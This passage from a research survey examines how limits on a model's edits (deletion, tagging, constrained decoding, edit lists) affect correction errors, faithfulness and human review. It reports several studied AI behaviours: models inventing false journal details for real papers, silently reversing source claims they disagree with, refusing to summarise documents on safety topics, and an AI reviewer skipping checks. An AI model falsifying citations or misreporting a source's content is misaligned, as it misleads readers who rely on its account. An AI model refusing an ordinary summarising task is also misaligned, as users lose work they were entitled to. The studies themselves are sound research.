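Deleting words from a text of n words can produce up to 2ⁿ versions. The number is lower if different deletions give the same text, as when a program removes either "had" from "had had". Picking from a recogniser's list of N candidates allows at most N outputs, however long the recording is. LaserTagger, which has a list of 500 phrases, has about 1,000 tags for each word, so n words have about 1,000ⁿ possible tag sequences, some of which produce the same text.

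| Limit | Four words | Twenty words |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of five candidates | 5 | 5 |
| Keep or delete each word | 16 | about 1 million |
| LaserTagger with 500 phrases | about 10¹² | about 10⁶⁰ |
| Free writing of the same length, 50,000 possible tokens | about 6 × 10¹⁸ | about 10⁹⁴ |

A smaller set of possible outputs is not always safer. The 16 outputs that deletion allows include a reversed diagnosis. LaserTagger's trillion possible outputs also include it, but they include "shortness of breath" only if the phrase list supplies those words.

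A limit also changes the odds among the outputs that remain. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work this out for systems that block forbidden tokens one step at a time. Let y* be the correct answer, with T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t on the way to y*. Then

P_allowed(y*) = P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

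Each Z_t is at most 1, so blocking tokens never makes the correct answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the constraint excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

The same formula holds for every wrong answer inside the limit, so blocking cannot make those answers less likely either. Suppose a model writes the correct note with probability 0.6, adds the invented symptom with probability 0.3, and reverses the meaning by writing "patient chest pain" with probability 0.1. If the program blocks the word "but" after "pain", the probability of the correct note rises to 0.9 and that of the reversed note stays at 0.1. In the AdapTrack example, the extra probability went instead to a wrong answer, the function matrix_power.

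The result also helps explain why constrained decoding sometimes lowered the share of Python programs that passed their tests. The rules must have excluded some correct programs, as they did with tf.int32, unless something else changed or the drop was due to chance.

### Seven kinds of error in LaserTagger and a free model

Malmi and colleagues looked through the worst outputs of LaserTagger and of the free-writing model they compared it with, on all four of their tasks. They found seven main patterns:

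| Error | Free model | LaserTagger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words | affected | not affected | "carbon fixation" became "carbon fixotrophically" |
| Repeated phrases | affected | not affected | "I'm your employee" became "I'm your company", with "company" again later on |
| Sentence ends too early | affected | less affected | "By the way, my favorite football team is." |
| Invented content | affected | less affected | "Tobacco smokers" became "anthropology smokers" |
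| Wrong pronoun or name | affected | affected | a female politician became "he" |
| Misleading rephrasing | affected | affected | "in no way responsible" became "responsible" |
| Lazy sentence splitting | not affected | affected | "Home world of the Marglotta. Located in the Sagittarius Arm." |

LaserTagger can't make up words because it works with whole words taken from the source or the phrase list. The free model assembles words from smaller pieces and can join pieces that don't belong together. LaserTagger can still copy a non-word from the source, and in one example it kept the misspelling "duaghter".

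The study calls repetition "virtually impossible" for the tagger in one place and only "unlikely" in another. The weaker claim is correct, because the tagger can insert "the" before an existing "the" if that word is on the phrase list.

LaserTagger would have to delete a long run of words to end a sentence too early, and its training data contained no such deletions. Malmi and colleagues found no case of this error, but they did find invented content from both models. LaserTagger changed "If you are interesedt" to "If you are play", presumably because "play" was on the list of words it could add and "interested" was not. A reader would notice that at once. The free model changed "512 bytes" to "256 bytes" in a sentence about computer storage, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the right figure.

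The example of misleading rephrasing comes from a sentence about an article defending the postal service. LaserTagger's version includes the words "postal service was responsible for the 1996 crash of Valujet Flight 592". It made this change only by deleting words, so a shorter phrase list would not have prevented the error. In another case, the output describes a woman who had adopted a Chinese girl as an adopted Chinese girl herself.

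Lazy splitting is the only pattern unique to LaserTagger. The model cuts a sentence in two without changing either part, which can leave a fragment. When a sentence had no good place to split, the free model tended to repeat large parts of it, while LaserTagger usually left it whole.

The table gives no rates, so "less affected" is only the researchers' impression. They chose which outputs to read by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference. Dropping one "not" from a long sentence hardly changes that score, so they probably missed some of the most misleading errors. The free model was also small, and a current language model would be unlikely to write "fixotrophically". The first two rows therefore matter less than they did in 2019, but deletion errors still matter as much.

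### Bad results from permitted edits

The most obvious remaining error is choosing the wrong permitted edit, such as replacing "interesedt" with "play". Even a small edit can do harm, such as one that confuses "hypertension" with "hypotension". For this reason, *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) proposes a weighted character error rate for OCR. A language model compares the output with the correct text and rates each single-character error from 0 to 4 by how much it damages the meaning. An edit gate or spelling penalty that counts only characters does not measure this damage.

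A model can also make the right kind of edit in the wrong place, as with LaserTagger's lazy splits. After training on only 29 examples, it correctly split a sentence about a library in "Delhi, India, it has over 35 branches" by replacing the second comma with a full stop. The same edit at the first comma would have separated Delhi from India. Search-and-replace formats have a similar problem when the quoted words occur twice, as with the two tablets in the earlier prescription example.

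Omission can mislead even if the program copies whole sentences. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines summaries made only of sentences copied from the source and sorts their problems into five types. Two concern words such as "she", which can lose the person they refer to or seem to refer to someone else. Two concern the links between sentences, which can be missing or wrong. The fifth covers other misleading selections, such as a biased choice of facts. For example, a report might say "The minister met the banker. She was arrested the next day", where "she" is the banker. If a summary drops the first sentence and puts the second after another sentence about the minister, the minister appears to have been arrested.

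Some errors remain because the system leaves the source text unchanged. When Fonseca Cacho's edit gate rejects a good change, the scanning error comes back. These errors are easy to overlook when comparing how much text systems invent, because a system that never edits would invent nothing.

Finally, the evidence may be wrong. A repair system that relies on a ten-year-old leaflet could replace a correct dose with an outdated one, and the change would pass every check against that leaflet. Evidence can also be true but irrelevant, like the sentence about a restaurant's menu that replaced one about its ambiance.

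### Whether limits can cause new errors

If a limit excludes the correct answer, the model has to give a different one, decline, or break the limit. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, set up a test in which declining was not an option. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known articles from peer-reviewed journals on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field where much of the best-known work appears at conferences. The prompt required a volume, issue and page numbers for every article. Twenty students then looked up the 250 results from each setting:

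| Setting | Real paper, but not from a journal | Real paper with false journal details | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and named real conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it far more often, but they also falsified more. For example, one moved a paper from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up a volume, issue and page range for it. Such an entry is harder to catch than an invented paper, because a search for the title finds a real one. The increase in invented papers is statistically significant for Gemini but not for GPT-5.2. (Niimi gives the 8.0% as 8.8% in one place, but his count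 is 20 papers out of 250.)

Reasoning produced more real journal articles as well as more false entries, so Niimi's description of this as a trade of honest violations for distortion is incomplete. With reasoning, the share of entries with none of the three faults, calculated by subtraction, rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. The restriction was the same in every setting, so the experiment shows the effect of reasoning but not that of the restriction.

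Constrained text correction benefits from the option to leave text unchanged. A tagger can always keep a word, and an edit gate can always restore the source. Constrained decoding for web requests has no such option if the model must supply every required argument before it can finish, so a model that lacks the correct value still has to write something.

### Structure snowballing

In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested the effect of restricting how a model describes its own mistakes. Qwen3-8B answered 100 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. If a checker rejected an answer, the model wrote a diagnosis and tried again, with up to five attempts in total. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one version, while in the other, constrained decoding made it pick one of five error types (looking in the wrong passage, missing the link between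 two facts, inventing something, reasoning badly or using the wrong format) and add a rule for the next attempt.

Accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with constrained ones. The constrained version missed 23 questions that the free version got right, and correctly answered 11 that the free version missed. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

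The model blamed formatting in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it repeated the same diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing". The model keeps adjusting the form of its answer and never reaches the underlying mistake. The other four diagnosis types were available throughout, so the failure was mainly a wrong choice among the types the constraint allowed.

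Sometimes the format really was the problem, because the checker required an exact match. One question asked how many centuries it took to build a group of dwellings, and the checker rejected "Three" because the expected answer was "three centuries". With free diagnosis, the model correctly identified the phrasing as the only problem but answered "Three" again. With constrained diagnosis, it wrote a rule giving the exact words to use, and the next answer passed. A less literal checker would have produced fewer formatting failures.

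The constrained version also removed the space where the model could reason about what had gone wrong, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the five categories. It also covers only one small model.

### What studies of output format imply for correction

Several studies have tried to separate the effect of blocking tokens from the effect of asking for a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format, even though the program blocked no tokens. In the other three, it appeared only with blocking. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points and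 blocking lowered them by another 1.6.

Nguyen and colleagues compared blocked and unblocked answers to the same prompt. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the program allowed only four-letter answers. With the same reasoning in both versions, this limit improved the results of all six models, for example from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The correct answer always has four letters, so the limit excluded only wrong answers. Such a rule is rarely available in text correction. Text garbled in radio transmission is an exception, since the receiver knows how many characters the message had.

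How much a format lowers accuracy also depends on how hard the task is for the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on competition mathematics with a prompt that asked for a long JSON record of the problem, the approach and each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the JSON record, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku on mathematics with JSON. The two results are compatible, because Fan used only the hardest problems and most of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough room to finish.

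Letting the model reason first and fill in the JSON afterwards brought Haiku back up from 54% to 82% in the same set of runs. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell only from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, or by seven answers out of 133.

None of these three studies tested text correction, where the losses would probably differ in size because a mathematics problem may need pages of working, while most of a corrected text is already in the source. The formula for blocked tokens does apply to correction, but only if the prompt stays the same. Asking a model for a list of edits instead of a full text changes the prompt, which can itself make the results worse. Qwen3-8B did much worse when it had to replace marked errors one at a time than when it rewrote the passage, largely because its answers had the wrong length or format. An edit gate follows Fan's remedy of letting the model work freely first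 and applying the structure later, and the evidence for edit gates comes from text correction.

### When the source is false

A source can contain a false statement that a faithful correction should keep. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the student's work may write that he was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. Although this is true, it misreports what the student wrote, and a teacher reading the summary would not learn of the mistake.

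Researchers replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones, then asked models to summarise or rephrase the texts or answer questions about them. They recorded whether each output contained the false detail, the true one, both or neither. When summarising, GPT-4o replaced the false detail with the true one in 5.35% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so about half as often. Many summaries left the detail out, so GPT-4o's rate was higher among cases where it mentioned either version.

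GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the details in the first quarter of a text, but only 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Wikipedia puts the most important facts first, so this difference may reflect the details' importance as much as their position. Instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the rate at which they restored details.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a much larger effect with claims that models have strong reasons to reject. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in one claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. The topics included health misinformation, social prejudice and mathematics, and each document presented its claim as the finding of a large study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported the claims that contradicted what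 models believe 66.7% of the time, 32.3 percentage points less often than the claims that agreed.

That gap includes both refusals and silent reversals of the claim. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarise in 46.6% of cases, where the reader can at least see that something is missing. It silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim silently in 46.9% of cases after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Silent reversals were very rare with real social media posts about health, where models tended to soften the claim instead.

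Stricter output instructions did not solve the problem. When asked for a nearly word-for-word copy of the document's conclusion, most open models became more faithful, but Claude's gap grew to 45.4 points. When models had to choose one of three labels for how a claim related to the document, they could no longer hedge, and the gap for open models widened.

The instruction to copy the text could not force the model to do so, but a program that does the copying itself can enforce it. A system that only deletes words could remove "US" from the description of a philosopher but could not replace it with "Chinese". An editing system with an open vocabulary could make that change with a single replacement. Whether it should depends on the job. Archives and teachers need the false statement as printed, while a fact-checking system is meant to replace it.

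A model can also report a false claim as written and add a separate note that it is false, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful. To try to improve faithfulness, they told models not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement, but five of the 15 models became less faithful overall. Gemma 3 12B had often reported false claims accurately with a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points.

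## What a reader can check in a list of edits

Developers of text-editing systems often describe them as interpretable. Malmi and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of such models, and Stahlberg and Kumar designed theirs partly to explain its corrections. The word can refer to four different abilities:

- seeing what changed
- tracing each word of the output to the source or to the model
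- replaying the edits on the source to get the same output
- knowing why the model chose those edits

An edit that replaces word 4 of "patient denies chest pane" with "pain" shows that "pain" came from the model and the other three words were copied. Anyone who has the original note can apply the edit and get the same corrected sentence. But the edit doesn't show why the model chose "pain". It would look the same whether the model used the context, the similar sound or a note memorized in training.

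Replaying confirms only that the program applied the list correctly, not that the edits are good.

### Comparing the two texts afterwards

A reader can get most of this without asking the model for edits. Zhang and colleagues express the replay requirement as an equation, which in the notation used so far is

apply(x, compare(x, y)) = y

A comparison program can turn any source text and its rewrite into a list of edits. If each edit gives its numbered position in the source, applying the list to the source reproduces the rewrite exactly. A user can therefore let a model rewrite freely and still get a list of every change. In a user study reported in *TreeWriter* (2026), one participant working in an ordinary AI editor asked for such a tool.

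A model's own list of edits isn't necessarily a better record of its decisions, either. Stahlberg and Kumar trained their model on faulty and corrected sentences, using comparison software to work out the edits between them. The model therefore learned to divide a correction into edits the way the software does.

The comparison does have to guess which words correspond, and sometimes two guesses are equally good. Suppose a free rewrite changes "patient denies chest pain" to "patient reports no chest pain". The shortest list has two edits, and there are two such lists:

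| Edits | Result if the reader accepts only the first | Result if the reader accepts only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "denies" with "reports"; insert "no" | patient reports chest pain | patient denies no chest pain |
| Insert "reports"; replace "denies" with "no" | patient reports denies chest pain | patient no chest pain |

Both lists produce the same sentence if the reader accepts every edit. But with the first list, a reader who accepts one edit and overlooks the other can reverse the doctor's finding, and the sentence will still look fine. A tool that joins neighbouring changes into one block, as Fonseca Cacho's does, avoids this by offering a single edit from "denies" to "reports no".

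Joining several changes into one edit can also hide the individual corrections. Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, discuss a sentence by a learner of German, "Ich möchte machen ein termin" ("I would like to make an appointment"). The correction is "Ich möchte einen Termin machen". A tool can list this as one three-word replacement, but a teacher would describe three corrections: "machen" moves to the end, "ein" becomes "einen" and "termin" gets a capital. If the tool has no operation for moving a word, it lists "machen" as deleted in one place and inserted in another, and the reader can't trace the inserted word back to the source.

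Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are minimal only in edit distance and are not linguistically meaningful. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) omits the list of edits when it asks a model to explain a correction, because fixing one error can take several edits. The researchers also tried including the list and found strengths and weaknesses in both versions.

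### What edits chosen in advance can add

Comparing the output with the original reveals an invented symptom only after the model has written it, while limiting the allowed edits can prevent it. The limit also narrows what the reader has to check. If a program can only delete words, the reader doesn't have to look for new facts and can concentrate on what is missing. If the edit format accepts any new text, the reader has to check for both.

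An edit can also carry a flag that marks whether it adds information. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests changes that the writer accepts or dismisses one at a time. Each suggestion contains the original words, the new words and the flag. The researchers labelled 200 suggestions by hand and agreed with the flag on 97.5% of them. The writer can use the flag to see which edits need checking against an outside source, but not whether the new information is true.

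Approving changes in small pieces also helps, because a reader can reject one bad change and keep the rest. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes an attempt to have a language model polish scientific papers without changing their content. None of 28 rewrites of whole papers passed the checks, because the model had altered hedges, claims of novelty or the distinction between planned and finished work. When the model edited single paragraphs, 70.5% of the edits that the researchers could check passed.

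The advantage comes from the size of the pieces, not from asking the model for edits. If each paragraph had a 70.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, a paper with 20 paragraphs would pass about once in a thousand attempts, so the higher pass rate for paragraphs doesn't mean that the model wrote more carefully one paragraph at a time. A comparison tool could have provided the same advantage by splitting the full rewrites into paragraphs.

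A reader who checks edits one by one can miss damage to the unchanged text around them. In the same study, a person reviewed some deletions that had passed the automatic checks and found that six left problems, such as an empty heading or an incorrect count of experiments. The list would show the deleted experiment but not the sentence elsewhere that still counts it.

### Error labels in Seq2Edits

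Seq2Edits, the system that Stahlberg and Kumar built at Google in 2020, gives each edit a label for the type of error. An edit has three parts: a tag, the position where a stretch of the source ends, and a replacement. Each stretch starts where the previous one ended. In the researchers' example, the source is "After many years he still dream to become a super hero." These are the first four edits:

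| Tag | Stretch of the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | After many years | After many years |
| Punctuation | (empty) | , |
| Keep | he still | he still |
| Subject–verb agreement | dream | dreams |

Later edits change "to become" to "of becoming". The model chooses the three parts of each edit in order:

P(edit) = P(tag) × P(end | tag) × P(replacement | tag, end)

Each probability also depends on the source and the earlier edits. The tag comes before the replacement and can therefore influence it, unlike a caption added afterwards.

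Stahlberg and Kumar tested this influence by giving the model the correct tags, which raised F0.5 on a development set of learners' writing from 50.0 to 57.5. Giving it the correct positions instead raised the score to 65.0, and giving it both raised it to 71.9. But a tag also indicates whether to change anything, and they suspect that this explains much of the gain from tags. The experiment therefore shows that the tags affect the output, but not that the model applies the grammar rule that a tag names.

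The model's tags were often wrong or missing. Without help, it labelled errors with 67.9% precision and 25.8% recall. When the researchers supplied the correct positions, precision rose to 94.7% and recall to 52.4%, so most of the wrong labels came from editing the wrong place.

The edit format lowered accuracy only slightly. A combination of five Seq2Edits models scored an F0.5 of 67.7 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with 68.2 for the researchers' free-writing system. On text by native speakers and advanced learners, which needs few edits, a single model was up to 5.2 times as fast as free writing. Stahlberg and Kumar call the network "as much of a black-box as a regular full sequence model" and don't claim that the tags reveal how it works.

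### Explanations of grammar corrections

A reader who asks why a correction happened may want to know which rule the original broke, why the writer broke it, or what led the model to change it. Research on explaining grammar corrections mostly addresses the broken rule, because that is what a learner needs. When a learner writes "ein" for "einen", the cause may be confusion about gender or about case, so Song and colleagues' explanation mentions both.

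Most of these explanations also come after the correction. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (2023), for example, describes a system that takes a faulty sentence and its corrected version, marks the words that show why the change was needed, and names the type of error. It could do this for any correction, including one made by a person.

Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 30 pairs of faulty and corrected German sentences and asked it to explain each change. It covered only 60% of the real edits, and about a third of the edits it described were wrong. In one case, it said the word "Sie" had moved when it was in the same place in both sentences. When the prompt included a handmade list of edits, GPT-4 covered 82% of the real edits, and 86% of the edits it described were right.

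An edit list can be used to explain corrections, even if a program extracts the list afterwards. Song and colleagues built a system that extracts the edits with a language model and then uses GPT-4 to explain them. Language teachers judged 93.9% of its German explanations and 98.0% of its Chinese ones to be correct. *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) likewise puts the extracted edits into the prompt so that the model explains each one.

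Newer models still make mistakes when explaining finished corrections. In *ArabiGEE*, Elhady, Kallas and colleagues (2026) wrote 324 standard explanations for errors in Arabic and asked six models to choose the right ones for 1,000 corrected words. One correction can need several explanations, such as one for the spelling and another for the grammatical case behind it. GPT-5.5 chose the full set correctly for 76.1% of the words, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 56.1%.

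GPT-5.5 added an explanation that matched nothing in the answer key 197 times, and chose the wrong explanation for a real problem 83 times. Qwen 3.5 Plus followed the scheme's rules in 97.7% of its groups of explanations, but got the full set right for only 55.7% of the words. The answer key is uncertain, because the two experts who wrote it disagreed on 28% of the words before discussing them. About 60% of those disagreements were oversights.

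### Whether the stated reason drives the edit

An explanation can be correct and still not describe what led the model to make the change. A researcher could test this by altering the source so that the stated reason no longer applies. For example, if a model's explanation for changing "dream" to "dreams" is that the subject is "he", the researcher could replace "he" with "they" and see whether the model leaves "dream" alone. Song, Elhady and their colleagues measured whether explanations were correct, not whether they described what led to the change. Direct tests of this kind seem to be rare in text correction.

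The closest experiment is in *EXCGEC* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models to correct Chinese grammar and explain the correction, in either order. Qwen1.5-7B had an F0.5 of 30.0 when it corrected first and 16.2 when it explained first. When it was given a reference explanation before correcting, its score rose to 68.0.

An explanation written before the correction has a large effect on it. But the reference explanations often contained the corrected words, in special brackets, so the model could copy them without using the reason given. Ye and colleagues also require explanations to be "faithful", but they use the word to mean that an explanation must be about a specific edit.

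Evidence from other tasks is more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to alter an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model predict how another would answer a modified question. Seeing the other model's explanation raised the predictor's accuracy by about five points for strong predictors and by 11–12 points for smaller open models. Explanations can thus contain information about a model's behaviour, but neither study tested corrections.

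Another approach is to show the reader examples that the model used in making a correction. *Interpretability for Language Learners Using Example-Based Grammatical Error Correction* (Kaneko, Takase and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks up similar corrections in its training data while it writes. For each token, it averages the ordinary model's probability with one based on these stored corrections. If the system inserts "a" in "They have tremendous problem", it can show the learner a stored correction that inserted "a" in "This has tremendous problem". People judged 68.8% of these examples useful, compared with 52.4% and 28.8% for examples from two separate search methods.

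The example on screen contributed to the choice of word, but it is only one of 16 in the calculation, and the ordinary model might have chosen the same word without any of them. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the example and run the correction again.

### How well people review edits

Few studies have measured how well people review a model's edits, so there is little evidence that edits are easier to verify. The two studies with the most detailed measurements are small and used older models. Neither compares people checking a list of edits with people checking the same changes marked in a full rewrite.

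In the main test of checking edits in InkSync, 35 people used GPT-4's suggestions to adapt travel emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers had arranged for about half the suggestions to contain factual errors. When people could only accept or dismiss each edit, they kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions. With a warning on edits that added information and a button that suggested web searches, they kept out 43.5%. When another participant also audited the finished email, the two together caught 73%.

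Even when people could see an edit clearly, they had to look up a claim about an unfamiliar place to find out whether it was true. Each check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six or so suggestions in a session would have taken about four and a half minutes of a five-minute task. People typically made only two checks.

An earlier test with 52 people compared ordinary chat replies with chat suggestions that appeared as edits in the document. People worked faster with the edits and rated them easier to integrate (4.3 out of 5, against 3.2 for ordinary replies). Emails written with the edits had slightly fewer language errors (11.6 against 12.8), but the difference wasn't significant. Full rewrites tempt some people to skip the review. In a survey of 64 professionals by Laban and colleagues, 17% said they copied a model's new version in full.

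The other study, *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (Lin, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), had nine professional translators review German translations of marketing text, with suggested edits visible for half the sentences. The translators accepted 79% of the suggestions. The suggestions reduced typing, and another translator who ranked the results preferred the sentences that had been reviewed with suggestions visible.

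The suggestions did not save time. Median review time was 367 milliseconds per character with them and 361 without. Translators spent 328 milliseconds per character on sentences where they accepted the suggestion and 841 where they declined it. Bad suggestions may have slowed translators down, though the sentences where they declined suggestions may also have been harder.

One translator said that after judging a suggestion, "I have to read the entire sentence again anyway" to look for errors the system had missed. Rereading was sensible, because on the full test set the system made only 9.4% of the edits that human reviewers had made. A short list of changes can mean that a text had few errors or that the system found few of them. Neither Lin's study nor InkSync's varied the length of the list, so neither shows whether short lists make people less careful.

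People seem to trust suggestions too readily. In the *TreeWriter* study, participants liked the highlighted changes, and the program asked for confirmation before applying them, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on misplaced trust, but the reviewer was an AI model whose prompt put a cost on checking. When the researchers told it that the drafts had a 3% error rate, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts. When they told it the true rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figures got through.
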